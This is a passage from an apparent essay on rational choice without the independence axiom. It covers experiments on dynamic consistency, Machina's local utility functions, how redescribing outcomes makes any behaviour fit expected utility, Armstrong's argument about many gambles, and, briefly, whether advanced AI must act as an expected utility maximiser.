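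### What people do when a branch closes

Economists have tested whether people keep to their plans or ignore closed branches. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) studied 157 people in Rotterdam with a card version of Ellsberg's urn. One bag held 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Bets on this bag paid €10 for the right colour and showed which subjects disliked unknown odds.

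A second bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards, with the same mix of colours in each hundred. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even won on 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the mix, while betting on red for both won on 66. The subjects then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even, and chose a colour again. If the card was odd, blue now had an unknown probability of winning, while red won on 33 cards in 100. Someone who disliked unknown probabilities could stay with blue and violate separability, or switch to red and violate dynamic consistency.

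Overall, 66% of subjects were dynamically consistent and 73% satisfied separability. Among the 51 subjects who disliked unknown odds, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. Of those in this group who at first combined blue and yellow, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their choice. Among the 66 subjects who were neutral about unknown odds, 21% violated dynamic consistency and 21% violated separability.

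The figure for dynamic consistency is probably too high. It includes many of the 43 subjects who chose red for both kinds of card, which gave them worse odds from the start. If we do not count those choices as consistent, the share falls to 39%. The stakes were also tiny, since one winning card in 200 is worth 5 cents.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that models of how people behave should give up dynamic consistency, but this does not settle which principle a rational agent should give up. A defender of separability will say that the 17 who switched were right to ignore cards that were no longer in play, and a defender of policies will say that they abandoned a better plan. The subjects did not know at first that they would choose again, so the experiment cannot distinguish those who reject resolute choice from those who never thought they had a plan to keep. Everyone also had the same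 starting point, so the experiment does not show how far back people would look if they had to choose their own.

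## What utility function such an agent has

Garrabrant first claimed that all of utility theory is wrong, then settled for saying that rational agents may have a utility function but don't have to. People who reply that rational agents must have one can mean three different things.

- Some function gives every lottery a number and ranks lotteries by it.
- Some function gives every outcome a number, and the agent ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.
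- If we describe outcomes in enough detail, some function on them makes everything the agent does count as maximising expected utility.

An agent that violates independence can still have a utility function that ranks lotteries, but it cannot rank them by the expected utility of their outcomes. If outcomes are described in enough detail, a utility function over them will fit almost any behavior, so the existence of such a function tells us very little about the agent.

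### Ranking without averaging

An agent has a ranking function if its preferences are complete and transitive, and if small enough changes in probabilities never reverse a strict preference. The couple in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* has one, the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. An agent that always maximises its chance of the best outcome, and considers the second-best only to break ties, has none. An arbitrarily small change in the chance of the best outcome can reverse its preference, and no single number can represent two priorities when the first always overrides the second.

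An agent has a utility function whose expected value represents its preferences only if those preferences satisfy independence, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem holds in both directions. The couple has no such function, because their preference between Boston and Atlanta changes with the chance of California, which violates independence.

Even if an agent maximises the average of some function, that function need not measure how good the outcomes are. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson describes a donor who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The donor may think every cure is equally good and still prefer the certain one. Expected utility theory allows this because the donor's utility can rise more slowly than the number of cures. *On The Independence Axiom* therefore rejects the argument that we should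 maximise expected utility because it averages how much we value each outcome.

### A utility function for small changes

The closest substitute for an averaging function comes from Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. In the same way, a smooth valuation is almost linear in probability near any given lottery, and a valuation that is linear in probability is an expected utility. So each lottery L has a local utility function, u(x; L), that correctly ranks small changes to L. Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, gives the general definition. For a finite list of outcomes, it becomes

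V(M) − V(L) ≈ Σ [M(x) − L(x)] u(x; L),

where M(x) and L(x) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome x. The error shrinks faster than the distance between the lotteries. If the local utility function is the same at every lottery, the agent maximises expected utility.

We can calculate the function for the couple. It is easiest to use the logarithm of their product, which ranks lotteries in the same order. Its local utility function is

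u(x; L) = (Alice's utility for x ÷ her expected utility under L) + (Bob's utility for x ÷ his expected utility under L).

Under "80% California, otherwise Atlanta", Alice's expected utility is 5.8 and Bob's is 8.6. California is worth 5 to Alice and 10 to Bob, so its local utility is 5/5.8 + 10/8.6 = 2.02. The table gives the other values and how much a unit of Alice's utility counts compared with a unit of Bob's.

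| Current lottery | California | Atlanta | Boston | Weight of Alice's utility relative to Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.02 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
| Atlanta for certain | 3.89 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 0.33 |
| Boston for certain | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 17.5% Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 2.28 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The function is accurate for small changes. If the couple starts from the plan in the top row and moves one percentage point of probability from Atlanta to Boston, the function predicts that their score will fall by 0.054, and the actual fall is 0.056.

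The weights change because the person with lower expected utility gets more weight. When the couple is sure to live in Atlanta, Bob expects a third of what Alice does, so each unit of his utility counts three times as much as one of hers. When California is likely, Bob expects a lot, and Alice's utility counts for more. Moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by 4 and lowers Bob's by 5, so it helps only if her utility has more than 1.25 times the weight of his.

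The local function can be wrong about large changes. At "Boston for certain", it ranks Atlanta above Boston, although the couple prefers Boston when it has to pick one. Adding a small chance of Atlanta raises the score, but replacing Boston altogether lowers it from 40 to 27. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, gives an explicit formula for the local utility functions of some common decision rules and notes that these functions change when risks change a lot.

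Economists can still learn from local utility functions by adding up small changes along a path from one lottery to another. Epstein explains that if every local utility function rises with money, the agent always prefers better odds of more money. If every one also flattens as money increases, the agent is risk-averse everywhere. Machina proposed that agents become more risk-averse as their prospects improve. This fits the Allais preferences, where people play safe when they have a good chance of $1M but gamble when they will probably get nothing.

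This method needs a smooth valuation. Rank-dependent valuations generally fail Machina's original smoothness condition, though a weaker condition is enough for his main results. For example, an agent might value a gamble at the expected value of the worse result from two independent plays. This valuation is rank-dependent, and if a gamble pays a prize with probability q and nothing otherwise, the prize gets weight q². If the agent's wealth is certain, it refuses a coin toss that wins $1.20 or loses $1, even if both sums are cut to a thousandth. An expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function would accept the toss once the sums were small enough.

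### What a single choice can show

With an 80% chance of California, the couple chooses Atlanta as the fallback even when it can randomise between Atlanta and Boston. An expected utility maximiser with utilities of 2.02 for California, 1.90 for Atlanta and 1.79 for Boston would do the same. Someone who saw only this choice would have no reason to suspect that the couple violates independence. But if they used these utilities to predict the couple's choice without California, they would wrongly predict Atlanta, when the couple would choose Boston.

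No single utility function over money fits both choices that the ticket holder in the money pump makes. It keeps a 1/2 chance of $3M when the trader offers $1M for it, which fits a utility function that gives $3M more than twice the utility of $1M, if getting nothing has utility zero. In a plain choice between the same two options, it takes the $1M, which requires $3M to have less than twice the utility of $1M.

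For agents that satisfy betweenness, we can always explain a single choice this way, as Gul and Lantto found for each decision tree. Epstein adds that the only thing about the options that affects the utility function is how good the best one is.

Without betweenness, even a single choice may be impossible to explain as maximizing expected utility. Suppose a mother with two children and one treat pays a penny to toss a fair coin for it, when she could give it to either child for free. No utility function over treats and money fits her choice, unless it assigns higher utility to having less money.

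So we can often explain one chosen policy with some utility function, but no single function explains the couple's or the ticket holder's choices across different problems.

### Putting the context into the outcome

We could try to recover a single utility function by describing the outcomes more fully, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Expected utility theory began with sums of money, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later versions cover outcomes such as getting stuck in the rain or carrying an umbrella in the sun. The standard reply about the mother adds still more detail by counting a treat won fairly as a different outcome.

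Disappointment offers a similar explanation of the Allais preferences. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1M a utility of 1 and $5M a utility of 1.5. A 10% chance of $5M then has an expected utility of 0.15, more than the 0.11 from an 11% chance of $1M. But a gamble with an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 1.04, more than a sure $1M, so these utilities cannot explain why people take the sure sum. Expected utility can explain both choices if "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is a separate outcome with a utility below −4.

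This explanation implies that the disappointment is more than four times as bad as missing out on $1M ordinarily is. Someone who felt this way should be much more willing to gamble if they knew they would later forget turning down a sure million. If this made no difference to their choice, disappointment would be a poor explanation.

Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function if we can describe outcomes in as much detail as we like. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem cyclic if we describe outcomes only by the fruit or vegetable, but we can also say that it values a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more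 than a carrot at time 3. More generally, we can give positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else.

The same trick works for any valuation V. We label each outcome with the lottery it came from and give every outcome of lottery L the utility V(L). The expected utility of L is then V(L), so the agent maximises expected utility by definition. But since no labelled outcome can appear in two lotteries, independence no longer restricts which lotteries the agent may prefer.

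*On The Independence Axiom* therefore separates an abstract version of the axiom, which no behaviour could violate, from an applied version about tangible things such as money, consumption and lives. The applied version is substantive, but restricting it to tangible things is too strict for someone who wants to defend independence, because this rules out the mother's concern for fairness from the start.

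A more useful limit is to choose the descriptions before seeing what the agent does and keep the same utilities in every problem. The mother can meet this standard. If, for each child, "gets the treat after a fair toss" has a higher utility than "gets the treat because I picked them", we can predict that she will pay a little for a toss, accept its result and refuse Ben's request for a second one. We need only four utilities, and they could turn out to be wrong. Gustafsson's limit on redescription would restrict the descriptions further.

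The couple is a harder case because their choice of city depends on the branches that closed, so we would need separate utilities for "Atlanta" and "Boston" for each different past. That long list would only restate the couple's product rule without explaining anything more. It would also count what could have happened as part of the outcome, which Fallenstein rejects.

*On The Independence Axiom* also discusses a defence by a forum writer called Academian that works without changing the outcomes. On this view, utilities represent only preferences strong enough that the agent would give up some probability of things that matter to satisfy them. A parent may like tossing a coin to decide which child gets a car, but not enough to sacrifice anything important for it. This defence could work for the mother if her preference for the toss is weak, but it doesn't work for the couple, who would accept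 a fall in the chance of California from 80% to about 63% to have Atlanta as the fallback instead of Boston.

Finer descriptions also cause trouble for rivals of expected utility. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) examines Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a rank-dependent theory of rational choice. Buchak motivates the theory with small examples like Allais's, where the outcomes are sums of money, but the theory's outcomes are supposed to include everything that matters. Under one natural description of the Allais gambles at that level of detail, her model is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse.

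An expected utility maximiser avoids this problem because, if "$1M" is really a gamble over many possible lives, it can work out the gamble's expected utility once and use that number wherever "$1M" appears. A rank-dependent agent can't do this, because the weight it gives each life depends on how that life ranks in the whole lottery.

### Many gambles at once

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, argues that an agent that faces enough gambles will behave much like an expected utility maximiser, even if its preferences violate independence. He assumes that the agent already has a utility scale and replaces independence with two conditions. The first is that the agent never prefers a gamble to getting its mean for certain. The second is that the agent values a gamble at nearly its mean if the results are tightly bunched: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such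 that the agent prefers any gamble with a mean μ > 0 and a standard deviation below δμ to getting (1 − ε)μ for certain.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse n independent gambles, each with a mean of β > 0 and a standard deviation below K.

1. If it accepts them all, the total has a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n.
2. As n grows, the standard deviation becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the mean. Once this fraction is below δ, the agent prefers accepting everything to a sure (1 − ε)nβ.
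3. If it refuses more than a fraction ε of the gambles, the rest have a total mean below (1 − ε)nβ. Since it doesn't love risk, it ranks them below that sure amount.
4. So it accepts at least a fraction 1 − ε of the gambles.

If each gamble has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, a hundred of them have a total mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100. A million have a total mean of a million and a standard deviation of only 10,000.

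The agent must evaluate the gambles together, as a policy chooser does. The agent that values a gamble at the average of the worse of two plays values one fair coin toss for 2.2 or nothing at 0.55, so it takes a sure 1 instead. It values ten tosses together at about 9.1, still below a sure 10. But it prefers the tosses once there are at least 39, and it values a hundred at 103.8. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, similarly argues that, under common assumptions about choice over time, Buchak's theory makes nearly the same recommendations as expected utility theory.

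Something similar happens to the couple, and local utility explains why. Suppose the rest of their life gives each of them an expected utility of 500, whichever city they choose. Boston now beats Atlanta by 256,540 to 256,027, and "otherwise Boston" beats "otherwise Atlanta" by 257,348 to 257,250. The reversal disappears because no choice of city changes either person's total by much, so the weights on their utilities stay nearly equal. For decisions that are small compared with everything else at stake, the couple acts almost as if it added the two utilities.

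Garrabrant's example is a large decision, about where to spend the rest of their lives. Wilkinson makes a similar point about theories that allow risk aversion. However many ordinary gambles a risk-averse agent faces, it will still play safe in some choice with high enough stakes, and decisions about careers or starting a war may be like this. Facing more gambles also doesn't help when two options have the same average. An agent that values a gamble by the average of the worse result from two plays will prefer a sure 1 to a fair toss for 2 or nothing, however often it gets the choice.

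Armstrong's argument also requires the gambles to be independent and their results to add up. A million bets on one coin toss are proportionally as risky as a single bet. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that gains and losses on invested wealth multiply. Their logarithms add up, but using them means choosing a logarithmic scale at the start, and Armstrong's argument gives no reason to choose one scale over another.

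An agent that satisfies independence will not necessarily come to care only about average money. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, calculates that at least 34 correct calls out of 100 would put the colleague ahead, and that the probability of this is more than 99%. But Ross (1999) explains that Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse one such bet at every level of wealth should also refuse any number of them.

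An expected utility maximiser whose risk aversion doesn't change with wealth can fit this description. It satisfies independence but never comes to rank packages of bets by their average winnings. If outcomes are measured in money, it violates Armstrong's condition about tightly bunched gambles, and if they are measured in its own utility, the results of separate bets don't add up. So facing many gambles pushes some agents towards maximising the average on a given scale, but this doesn't show that they must satisfy independence or which utility function they should have.

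### Predicting what advanced AI will do

Bales examines an argument that Omohundro first sketched and Yudkowsky developed, though Bales says Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. The argument is that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation, and anything that doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable, so such systems will act as if they maximise it. Bales replies that no one has given an exploitation argument for continuity, and that a system may lose more than it gains by avoiding every possible money pump. He also cites Thornley's case that no exploitation argument works for completeness in advanced AI, though Bales suspects that one does succeed when the aim is to model how a system behaves. The argument is also weak on independence, because a system that violates it can still avoid every money pump it foresees by following its best policy, provided its ranking satisfies dominance.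 If the conclusion is only that some utility function fits what the system does, we can't predict anything from it, because some utility function fits any behaviour. A useful prediction requires evidence about which outcomes the system distinguishes and whether it weighs them the same way in different problems. If the system is like Garrabrant's couple, a utility function that fits its behaviour in one setting could give the wrong prediction in the next.
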